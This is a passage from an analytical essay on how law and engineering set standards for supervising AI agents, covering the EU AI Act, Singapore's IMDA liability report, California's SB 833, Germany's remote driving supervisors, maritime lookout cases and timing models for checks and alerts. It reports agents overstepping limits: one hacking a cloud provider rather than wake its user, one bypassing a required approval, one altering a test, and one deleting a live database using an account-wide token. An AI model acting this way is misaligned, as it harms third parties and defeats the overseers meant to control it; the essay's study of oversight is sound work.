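- interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

This covers most of what a supervisor needs, but a provider may not be able to fully deliver two of the items. Some agents have no safe state in which to halt, and warning the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment did not protect them from the AI's bias.

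The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, compared with 30 days in the MASS Code.

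Neither article specifies how often a person must check the system. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the deployer remains free to organise its own staff. The provider's instructions therefore matter a great deal. If they require a weekly review of a sample, a deployer that does this has a good argument that it has complied, even if a fault could cause damage within hours. The provider knows the system best, but it may know little about the deployer's business, and it has a commercial reason not to tell customers that they need staff to monitor the system overnight.

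Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database, is the only use for which the Act specifies how many people must check the system's output. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control where it would be disproportionate, even though a false match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

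Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. The duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, in August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a provider who follows a published standard has complied, so a future standard on oversight could supply the detail that Article 14 leaves out.

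### Whether the AI Act reaches a general-purpose agent

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to include them, but the oversight duties apply only to agents classed as high-risk. Transparency rules and bans on practices such as harmful manipulation still cover other agents, but don't require anyone to watch them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

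Even after 2027, the Act would apparently not have required anyone to watch the warehouse company's coding agent overnight. The agent is a tool for writing software, and the Act's list of critical infrastructure covers road traffic and supplies such as water, gas and electricity, but not cold stores.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by what its provider intends it for, judging by the instructions, terms and advertising. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

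Read literally, this could include many of the agents on sale, because they are sold mainly on their versatility. Oddly, a company that had such an agent tidy up its documentation might need a trained overseer for the job, because Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems whatever they use them for. Providers will probably respond by consistently ruling out hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses. Deployers could then use the agents for everything else, including updating cooling systems, with no oversight duty under the Act. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

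A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Under the same draft, a company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may have changed the agent's intended purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to design the system for oversight as well as carry out that oversight. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reads the drafts to mean that an agent stays in the high-risk class even if a person approves its decisions, and that the Commission would assess linked agents as one system, so a company could not avoid the duties by splitting the job among several agents.

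*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. A supervisor would need the same list to know what to watch.

### Singapore and the agent that would not wake its user

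In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It recommends limiting what an agent can access and requiring a person's approval at certain checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. In May, IMDA published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), in which a working group of more than 20 people from the country's legal community considers who should pay when an agent does harm.

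The group based much of its discussion on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She keeps her card details in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, and gives the agent access to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it thought it should consult Alice, but concluded that she would be asleep and the class might fill up.

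Z and its customers want compensation. The group went through the requirements of negligence one by one:

1. **Duty of care.** Everyone involved could foresee that carelessness might hurt people like Z and its customers. But Company Y may have had too distant a relationship with them to owe them a duty, since otherwise it might owe one to the whole world.
2. **Breach.** The group considered what each party controlled. Company Y could test whether its agent followed instructions and give users a way to oversee it. Alice could write careful instructions and monitor the agent.
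3. **Causation.** The agent ignored the instructions it had, so better ones might not have helped. However, its written reasoning may not be an accurate account of why it acted.
4. **Remoteness.** The parties are liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, and hacking a cloud company is a long way from booking a class.

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". It questioned how much monitoring to expect of her, because an agent that might do something unexpected at any moment would need watching constantly. Judge Haight had less sympathy for the sleeping sailor, Granholm, but the difference is defensible. Granholm knew the sea and chose a voyage on which he would have to sleep, whereas Alice used a product that a company offered to the public for everyday tasks, and she had told it to ask first.

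A business would probably get less sympathy than Alice. The group considered treating her as a deployer because she had set the agent's goals and limits, but decided to keep treating her as a user. It generally thought that anyone who puts too few safeguards in place, particularly over things they control, falls below the standard of care. A deployer can also fall below it by choosing an unsuitable job for the agent. Some members thought deployers should also guard against the particular risks of the work they give the agent.

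On this approach, the warehouse company would be in a weak position. It knew that its software kept other people's food cold, so the owner of the food was a much more obvious victim than Z's customers. It controlled the agent's permissions and chose to let the agent update live systems at night. It would also struggle to argue that the loss was too remote because, as the group notes, the law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. Spoiled food is an obvious result of a bad cooling update, even if nobody expected the agent to alter a test.

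The group was less sure about a kind of harm that nobody could have predicted. Some members argued that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so those who build and use them accept the risk. That argument would make remoteness almost meaningless, because any harm would count as foreseeable. The group accepted that such harm could happen even if every party took reasonable care, which is one reason some members saw benefits in strict liability.

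The group discussed a real incident much like the warehouse case. An agent had fixed a bug and was ready to release the fix, which needed approval from the head of engineering. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. The company had given the right person the power to stop the release, but the agent could act without him. This kind of approval step needs to be impossible for the agent to bypass, and someone needs to be available to give approval.

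The group gives only general guidance on how closely a deployer must watch. It says deployers could monitor routine, low-risk tasks and deal with exceptions, and require human authorisation for more significant decisions. The group admits that it is difficult to say what level of safeguards is reasonable, so a company in Singapore still can't look up whether a check every four hours is enough.

### California's attempt at a continuous watch

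California's Senate Bill 833 would have applied to state agencies that used AI to run critical infrastructure or control access to it. The bill became milder as it went through the legislature, according to the versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). An early version declared an intention to ban AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. A later one allowed AI but required a person to monitor it in real time and approve every action beforehand. By July 2025, the bill let an agency replace these approvals with periodic reviews if its oversight staff found the approvals "substantially disruptive".

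According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), each agency would have had to put at least one employee in charge of oversight. That employee would have taken training and assessed the system every year. The exception covered only the approvals, so real-time monitoring would have continued. Monitoring a system around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people working 40 hours each, so one trained employee could have organised the monitoring but not done it all alone.

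The exception was badly drawn, because it depended on how much the approvals would disrupt the system and not on how much harm the system could do. Approvals tend to disrupt the fastest systems most, and those systems leave a person the least time to correct a mistake. Disruption is sometimes a good reason to drop approvals. California's transport department, for example, has tried AI that adjusts traffic signals to live traffic, and nobody could sensibly approve every change. The bill also set no interval for the periodic reviews. It did not expressly give the person monitoring the system any power to stop it, so once an agency had dropped the approvals, that person might only have been able to watch.

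Almost no one voted against the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records votes of 37 to 0 in the Senate and 15 to 0 in an Assembly committee. The bill then spent more than a year in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deals with costs. According to CalMatters, it was still held in committee on 13 August 2026. The two-year session's deadline for passing bills came at the end of that month, so the proposal would have to start again.

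Even if it had passed, agencies might have been slow to recognise that they used such systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a state survey on a related category, "high-risk automated decision systems". All 198 bodies that replied reported having none, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI in state government. EU law has a similar weakness because providers first assess whether their own systems are high-risk, although authorities can check their assessments.

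A narrower Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, did take effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the system.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's approach is nearly the opposite of SB 833's. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle throughout the journey, but must respond when it sends an alert.

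Suppose a driverless shuttle is stuck behind a lorry unloading in its lane and can pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle stops, proposes a way round, and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the shuttle drives itself round the lorry. If it reaches the limits of what it can handle, or loses its radio link, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", usually by turning on its hazard lights and stopping in the safest place it can find. The supervisor must then contact any passengers at once.

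This is periodic supervision, like a duty engineer's watch over an unattended engine room. It is reasonable because the law sets the harder requirements for the vehicle, which must be able to drive without supervision, detect its own limits, and alert the supervisor early enough for them to respond. The authorities also approve the vehicle and its operating area before it carries anyone.

An AI agent could work under the same rule only if it recognised when to call for help, which the agent in the warehouse case did not. Alice's agent is a harder problem, because it recognised that it should ask and then reasoned its way out of asking. The German rule would suit an agent that can pause safely and has reliably called for help in tests, but it would be a poor model for one whose main fault is failing to detect problems or choosing not to report them.

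### A person on watch who cannot oversee

Several of these rules may require someone to supervise an AI system without ensuring that the person can do the job. Htin, a privacy and AI lawyer, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that both Article 14 and SB 833 require human oversight but assume that people have the attention and technical insight to provide it.

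His evidence includes the vigilance decrement and automation bias. He also describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover. Both pilots were trained, had full authority and had the instruments in front of them, which is nearly everything that Article 26 requires of an overseer.

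Htin is also concerned about who gets the blame. After the self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Uber, which was testing the car, reached a civil settlement with her family. Htin calls a person in the driver's position a "liability sponge" because they absorb the blame for a badly designed system. The driver is an imperfect example because watching television is a more serious lapse than letting one's attention drift, but a company that gives someone hours of passive monitoring should expect both lapses.

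He then connects this to the Learned Hand formula, which some American courts use to decide what care is reasonable. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each night of causing $1 million in damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a night, so on a simple reading the company should pay $400 for a night watcher. That assumes the watcher catches every fault. One who catches three in ten would prevent only $300 of the expected loss, and would not be worth the $400. A court that looks only at whether someone was present could therefore require a watch that costs more than it saves, or excuse a company whose watcher was nearly useless.

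Htin's criticism applies better to the Californian bill than to the EU's law. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU law require much more than a person's presence, including training, authority, support and a system that people can interpret and stop. Their main gap is that neither clearly requires a deployer to test whether its overseer catches problems.

The other gap is time. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Article 14 of the AI Act covers information and Article 26 covers authority, but neither mentions time, so an overseer could have a stop button and only two seconds to press it. The MASS Code and the German law both mention time.

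Supporters of flexible wording can reasonably answer some of these objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill's exception as "necessary flexibility" to fit oversight to each agency's circumstances. The AI Act's proportionate standard can be defended in the same way, since it has to cover both exam marking and surgical robots, and no fixed interval would suit both. Rule 5 doesn't set an interval either, and it has worked tolerably well for decades.

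But Rule 5 is flexible only about how a crew keeps watch, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a crew knew enough to judge the danger. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and no court has yet had to decide what that means. Htin would address this by placing specific duties on developers and deployers. A smaller change would keep the flexible wording but require deployers to show that their overseers notice faults and can act on them in time to prevent damage.

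## Comparing continuous, periodic and remote supervision by the time left to act

A deployer can largely tell whether a supervisor can act in time by comparing estimates of how quickly a fault does lasting damage and how quickly the supervisor responds. The same comparison works for someone who reads a log all night, someone who checks in every few hours, and someone who monitors a ship only through a satellite link.

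### One test for every watch

The time to harm is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and damage that nobody can undo. To prevent the damage, a supervisor has to notice the sign, work out what it means, and act before that time runs out:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

In symbols, the test is n + u + a < W. The time to act, a, includes the time the action takes to work, such as the minutes a ship needs to turn. The response time, r, is u + a, so the test can also be written as n + r < W.

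A supervisor can sometimes save time by acting before understanding the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar chain, from detecting a problem to intervening, and notes that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can work before anyone knows what is wrong. If the engineer at the warehouse company had been under standing orders to pause the agent whenever it changed a test, she could have waited until morning to find out why it had done so.

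Engineers in the process industries use a related measure called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not work. It is measured from the failure, whereas the time to harm is measured from when somebody could first detect the failure. The difference matters for silent faults. If an agent corrupts a company's accounts for a month and no sign appears until the last good backup has gone, the process safety time is a month but the time to harm is zero, so no supervisor could pass the test.

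The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same reasoning to plants that rely on operators to do something by hand. Under NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), operators should have more time than the task requires, counting diagnosis, communications, travel and calling in extra staff. Independent reviewers should check the time estimates, and crews should then perform the task in real time on a simulator. There should also be a margin, for example enough time to recover from the worst single mistake an operator could plausibly make. A margin of less than 30 minutes brings a closer review. The warehouse engineer had 20 minutes to stop the update, so her case would have needed that review even if she could have responded instantly.

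Nuclear engineers can calculate the time available to act from the physics of the plant, but nobody can do that for an agent that might misread its instructions in many ways. A deployer can still list what the agent has permission to do, estimate how quickly each action could cause harm, and plan for the shortest time. An average would be misleading, because many slow, harmless actions don't give anyone longer to stop a fast, destructive one.

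### Continuous watching and the unread log

Under continuous supervision, the time to notice a fault should be close to zero, but only if the supervisor keeps up with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Suppose an agent writes 600 words of log a minute and its supervisor reads 240. After an hour, she has read only what the agent wrote in the first 24 minutes, so she is 36 minutes behind and falling further behind. Even though she has been reading the whole time, she would now be too late to stop any fault that does its damage within half an hour.

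A supervisor could keep up with the agent by reading a filtered log, but she would then depend on the filter. She also becomes less likely to notice a fault in front of her as a long watch goes on, so she will miss some even if she keeps up.

### Checks at set intervals

Suppose a supervisor checks every T hours, and a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks. The next check is then anywhere from zero to T hours away. It comes in time only if it falls within the first W − r hours, because she needs the remaining r hours to respond. As long as r is shorter than W, the chance that a check prevents the harm is

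d × min(1, (W − r)/T)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values and d is the chance that the check finds the fault.

If a fault does lasting damage in four hours and responding takes one hour, the supervisor has to look within three hours of the fault starting. If she checks every eight hours, the chance that she looks in time is (4 − 1)/8, or 3/8. If she also finds only four out of five faults when she looks, her checks prevent the harm 30 per cent of the time. To be sure of looking in time, she has to check at least every three hours. If a company set the interval at four hours to match the time to harm, she would look too late for a quarter of the faults, because she needs an hour to respond.

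The longest gap between checks can be much longer than the average. Checks at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. average one every eight hours but leave a 16-hour gap overnight. For an agent that works only at night, the chance of a timely check falls to 3/16.

Checking more often than every three hours gives a supervisor a second chance to catch some faults. If the two checks were independent, a supervisor who finds 80 per cent of faults at each check would find 96 per cent of the faults checked twice. The checks are rarely independent, because someone who believes a misleading summary at midnight will probably believe it again at 2 a.m.

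### Alerts and the supervisor's queue

An alert can cut the time to notice to seconds, provided that the supervisor is free. Suppose each agent raises six alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes. One agent then uses 12 minutes of every hour, and five agents use all 60. For N agents that each raise m alerts an hour, with s minutes per alert, the share of her time they take is

N × m × s / 60

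Delays build up well before that share reaches one. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, applies a standard queueing formula to requests for human decisions. For one supervisor, alerts that arrive at random and handling times that vary around two minutes, the formula gives these average waits before she starts on an alert:

| Agents | Share of her time | Average wait |
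|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 40% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 3 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Two minutes per alert may be optimistic. For industrial control rooms, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console. It assumes an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the correction take effect. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten is a flood. A single agent raising six alerts an hour would reach that target by itself. These benchmarks are for large plants, and according to the guidance, other industries should adjust them. Still, a supervisor who investigates each alert properly could easily need longer than two minutes.

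Most alerts will also be false if faults are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million. Checking them at two minutes each would take a supervisor 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

A company can try to give the supervisor more time by setting alerts to go off earlier. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says that alarm levels should leave operators enough time for a defined response before conditions get worse. But an earlier alert usually rests on weaker evidence, so it produces more false alarms and a longer queue of alerts to check, which can use up the time gained.

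Past some point, asking a person about more actions makes the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. Sending the reviewer everything let more dangerous actions through than sending a selection. The result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it does not show where the limit lies for real people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Deployers should therefore measure how long alerts wait, as well as whether anyone answers them.

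### Watching from a distance

Remote supervisors also face delay, lost connections and missing information. The total delay, q, includes the time for information to reach the supervisor and for her command to get back, so the test becomes n + r + q < W. A second or two on a satellite link hardly matters to a ship in open water. With AI agents, the longer delay often comes from software that reports in batches. A dashboard that refreshes every 15 minutes could have used up most of the warehouse engineer's 20 minutes.

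Lost connections and missing information reduce the chance of seeing the fault at all. If the link works for a fraction c of the time, and the data reveal a fraction v of faults, periodic checks prevent the harm with probability

c × v × d × min(1, (W − r − q)/T)

In the eight-hour example, if the link works 98 per cent of the time and the data reveal 90 per cent of faults, the 30 per cent would fall to about 26 per cent, even with no delay.

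Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the problems are unrelated, but a storm at sea can endanger a ship and disrupt her link at the same time. The 98 per cent figure also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. The missing 2 per cent is about 14 hours a month, which would do little harm if spread over thousands of brief interruptions, but a single 14-hour outage would leave the ship unsupervised overnight.

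### A day's orders, an approaching ship and a deleted database

Apart from the facts of the real database deletion, the figures in these three cases are illustrative.

A purchasing agent orders spare parts from suppliers that accept cancellations for 24 hours. Its supervisor needs an hour to investigate and cancel a doubtful order. If she reviews the orders once a day, a bad order has a 23/24 chance of being reviewed in time, and if she reviews them twice a day, it is certain to be. Watching every order as the agent places it would add almost nothing. But nobody checks the orders between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, and a bad order placed during those 64 hours has only a 36 per cent chance of being reviewed in time. The company could pay someone to check on Saturday and Sunday, but it would be simpler to have the agent hold its weekend orders until Monday.

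The ship has much less time. It is crossing open water at 14 knots with nobody on board and an operator on duty ashore. A large ship approaches head-on at 18 knots and appears on radar at 12 nautical miles. The distance closes at 32 knots, so the ships will collide in 22.5 minutes unless one of them turns. If the alert takes one minute, the operator takes six to understand the situation and the turn takes four, the response takes 11 minutes and leaves 11.5 to spare. Six minutes is about what ships' masters estimated for a routine call. With half-hourly checks instead of an alert, the chance of a check coming in time would be only 42 per cent.

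The 11-minute response is too slow if the sensors first detect a small, barely moving yacht at two miles, because the ship will reach it in under nine minutes. An operator who had been following the screens might need only one minute to understand the situation, which would cut the total response to six minutes. Following the logic of Rule 6, on safe speed, slowing the ship to seven knots would also work, because the operator would then have 17 minutes.

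The database case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage. In the account published by the cloud provider, Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. It found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and sent the command through an interface that deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only looked unavailable.

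Nine seconds is too short for any human supervisor to intervene, since even people already at the controls can need 20 seconds or more to take over. Someone reading every line might have become suspicious earlier, when the agent found the token, but could not have stopped the command once the agent had sent it.

Railway then lengthened the time to harm by delaying deletions through that interface for 48 hours, as it already did on its website. If responding takes an hour, a daily check would always come in time to save the data, but it would not prevent the outage, which starts as soon as the database disappears. One action can cause harms at different times, so a company needs to run the test for each harm.

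### When no human watch is fast enough

If the response time alone is as long as the time to harm, even an attentive supervisor cannot prevent the harm. The NRC advises considering automation when operators cannot act successfully in the time available. For an AI agent, a company can require approval before the agent acts, set a hard limit on what it can do, or delay the effect of its actions, as Railway did.

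Prior approval works because the time to harm does not start until somebody agrees to the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request made only after an irreversible action notifies the supervisor but gives them no control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests requiring confirmation for steps that change something, but not for steps that only read.

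In an example from Besanson, a company holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for a manager's decision. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. Refusal is a sensible default for a purchase that can wait, but it could be dangerous for an agent defending a network against an attack. Allowing an action when nobody answers would remove the safeguard when managers are busiest.

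Waiting for approvals delays an agent's work, but a company can limit the delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, while the agent continues with the rest, and checking the suspended steps again before they run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing approvals requires care, because a short record without accidents is weak evidence that rare accidents won't happen.

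Some agents act too often for anyone to approve each step. A company whose agent changes prices 1,000 times an hour can instead cap how far it may move any price. The agent must not be able to change such a limit. PocketOS's agent had a token for the whole account, although Railway offered tokens restricted to a single project. A single-project token would have protected anything outside that project without anybody watching. A limit does not prevent harm within it, however, so a company may still need to review the agent's permitted actions, though less often.

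Delay is often the best of these options where it is possible, because the agent can still work fast and people can still correct it. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But delay doesn't suit every action. A company can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, but a trade that depends on the current price may be worthless by then. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may take consequential actions that cannot be reversed.

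### What a watch is worth

Supervision can leave enough time to act and still cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The Hand formula, which comes from a case about an absent watchman, tests for this by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The precaution is required if B < P × L.

On 4 January 1944, the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours, and nobody knew she was leaking. She sank with her cargo of flour about 15 minutes after breaking loose, so someone checking on her every few hours would probably not have saved her either.

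In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) wrote that there was no general rule on when a bargee's absence is negligent. It depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how much damage she would do, and the burden of adequate precautions. Because the harbour was crowded and working in wartime haste, he held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, adding that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

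A watch catches only some faults, so P × L has to be multiplied by the chance that the watch works, which the formula for periodic checks gives. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing €500,000 of damage, an expected loss of €500 a day. As before, the time to harm is four hours, the response takes one hour, and a check finds 80 per cent of faults. Each check costs €30.

| Checks | Chance of preventing the harm | Expected loss prevented per day | Cost per day |
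|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 hours | 30% | €150 | €90 |
| Every 4 hours | 60% | €300 | €180 |
| Every 3 hours | 80% | €400 | €240 |
| Every 2 hours | 88% at best | €440 at best | €360 |

The last row assumes that second looks are independent. A court applying the Hand test would do better to compare the extra cost of a precaution with the extra loss it prevents, because every row passes if the court compares only the totals. Going from three-hourly to two-hourly checks costs another €120 a day and prevents at most another €40 of loss, so three-hourly checks are enough. Continuous watching at €50 an hour would cost €1,200 a day, more than the entire expected loss. If a hard limit removed the danger and cost only €50 a day in slower work, it would be better than any of these.

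The table depends on an uncertain estimate of the chance of damage. If the true chance is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, the expected loss falls to €50 a day and none of the checks is worth its cost. Few companies could tell those two rates apart. Htin criticises the formula for this, and adds that the burden can be just as unclear. A hospital may use an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, and it is hard to put a price on having a doctor check them. He also worries that a court looking back on an accident may find it obvious that the company should have done more.

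Htin suggests that incident reports and insurers could supply better figures, because a premium puts a price on the expected loss. This should help with common accidents, but insurers will have little experience of rare, very large ones for some time. The formula also requires a court to measure deaths and injuries in the same units as staff costs, which many people would reject. It is most useful for comparing two precautions against the same harm, where an error in P or L affects both.

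### The three standards side by side

Periodic supervision has two rows because checks and alerts fail in different ways. The remote row applies in addition to whichever timing the supervisor uses.

| Standard | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Faults that leave longer than the response time, including kinds that nobody set an alert for | Damage within seconds, faults in an unread backlog, and rare signs late in a long watch | A person for every hour the agent works, with others to relieve them |
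| **Periodic, by checks** | Slow faults, if the interval is no longer than W − r | Fast faults, and slower ones that fall in a night or weekend gap | A few minutes per check, multiplied by the number of checks |
| **Periodic, by alerts** | Foreseen faults, while the supervisor is free to respond | Faults that trigger no alert, and alerts that wait too long in the queue | Someone on call, and the time they spend on false alarms |
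| **Remote** | Faults that show up in the transmitted data | Anything the data leave out, and faults that do their damage during a delay or an outage | Sensors, links and a plan for losing contact |

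## Proving a failure to keep watch and dividing the blame

If an agent does damage while its supervisor is looking elsewhere, the person who suffers the loss has to prove that the supervisor was not watching. The supervisor may not remember what she was doing, or may not want to say. Judges in collision cases have long had the same difficulty with lookouts, and they let a claimant prove a poor watch without knowing what the lookout was doing at the time. They agree less about how to prove that a better watch would have prevented the collision.

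### The light under the bridge

At about three in the morning on 17 February 1974, a tug was taking a barge up the Harlem River in New York. The barge carried a crane whose top was about 100 feet above the deck. The tug's mate sounded three blasts to ask if the lift bridge ahead was fully raised. The bridge tender answered with two, meaning it was not, because a subway train was crossing. The mate waited about five minutes and went ahead when, by his account, he heard the three blasts that meant the way was clear. The crane hit the bridge, which had stopped about 18 inches too low.

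A light under the bridge showed green when the bridge was fully raised and red when it was not. The light was in the line of sight of the tug's lookout, but he never checked it because he was watching the tip of the crane. He said that the bridge had looked fully open, but did not explain why. The Second Circuit's *Moran Towing & Transportation Co., Inc. v. the City of New York* (1980) held him negligent. It quoted a rule from an 1899 case that an unexplained failure to see what proper watchfulness would have revealed is "conclusive evidence of a defective lookout". The mate was not blamed because he was busy keeping the tug in the middle of the channel.

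Under this rule, a claimant has to prove only that there was something to see and that the lookout missed it. The lookout's side then has to explain why. If an alert about an altered test had stayed on the warehouse engineer's screen for twenty minutes while she was on watch, a court could infer that she was not watching properly, even without evidence that she had fallen asleep.

But the rule depends on knowing what there was to see. Anyone could find out where the light on the bridge was, whereas only the log shows what an agent's supervisor could have seen, and her employer usually holds the log.

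### A bell instead of a foghorn

A claimant also has to show that the bad lookout helped cause the damage. The U.S. Supreme Court made this much easier in *The Pennsylvania* (1873).

Four years earlier, the sailing vessel Mary Troop was moving at about one mile an hour in dense fog, some 200 miles from New York. The law required a sailing vessel under way to sound a foghorn, and one not under way to ring a bell. Her crew rang a bell, although they had a good foghorn and had used it the day before. The steamer Pennsylvania, doing seven knots, cut her in two, and six people drowned.

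The steamer was clearly going too fast. The Mary Troop's owners argued that the bell had made no difference, and witnesses disagreed about which signal carried further. The court refused to settle that point. It held that when a ship breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions, her owner must show that the breach "could not have been" one of the causes, not merely that it probably wasn't. The court admitted this involved speculation, but said the Mary Troop's crew had made it necessary by breaking the rule. Nobody could know how far a foghorn would have carried that morning, so her owners could not meet the burden and had to share the loss equally. When the owners of her cargo sued in England over the same collision, the courts there put all the blame on the steamer.

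The tug's owner in the bridge case lost on the same ground. The poor lookout itself breached a statute, and the owner could not show that it had made no difference. The owner had to bear 25 per cent of the damage. The city had to bear the other 75 per cent because its bridge tender had given the wrong signal.

Most maritime countries rejected such presumptions in a 1910 convention, reproduced in the UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913). Article 6 abolishes "all legal presumptions of fault" in collision cases. Under Article 2, if the cause remains in doubt, those who suffered the damage bear the loss. The Irish Statute Book's *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911* (1911) repealed a British provision that treated a ship as at fault whenever it had broken the collision regulations, as the convention required.

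The United States never joined the convention, and in 2007 an American appeal court had to choose between the two rules. Three ships met in fog in the English Channel in 2002, and none of them sounded a foghorn or used the radio in the 15 minutes before two of them collided. According to the UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention*, the owner of one ship argued that the American presumption was only a matter of procedure, so an American court should apply it whatever the convention said. The court disagreed and applied the convention, because it thought the presumption imposed a burden so heavy that it could determine who was liable.

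### When only the deployer has the log

The convention's approach works fairly well for two ships, because each usually has a surviving crew and its own records. Someone whose food has thawed because of another company's agent has no such witnesses or records. IMDA's working group in Singapore noted that cost, delay and trade secrets can prevent a claimant from getting the full facts.

Under the ordinary rule, a deployer can even benefit from keeping no log. Suppose a company should check its agent every eight hours but never does. In the earlier example, a check could prevent the damage only if it came within three hours of the fault, and such a check found the fault four times in five. Checking every eight hours would therefore prevent the damage 30 per cent of the time.

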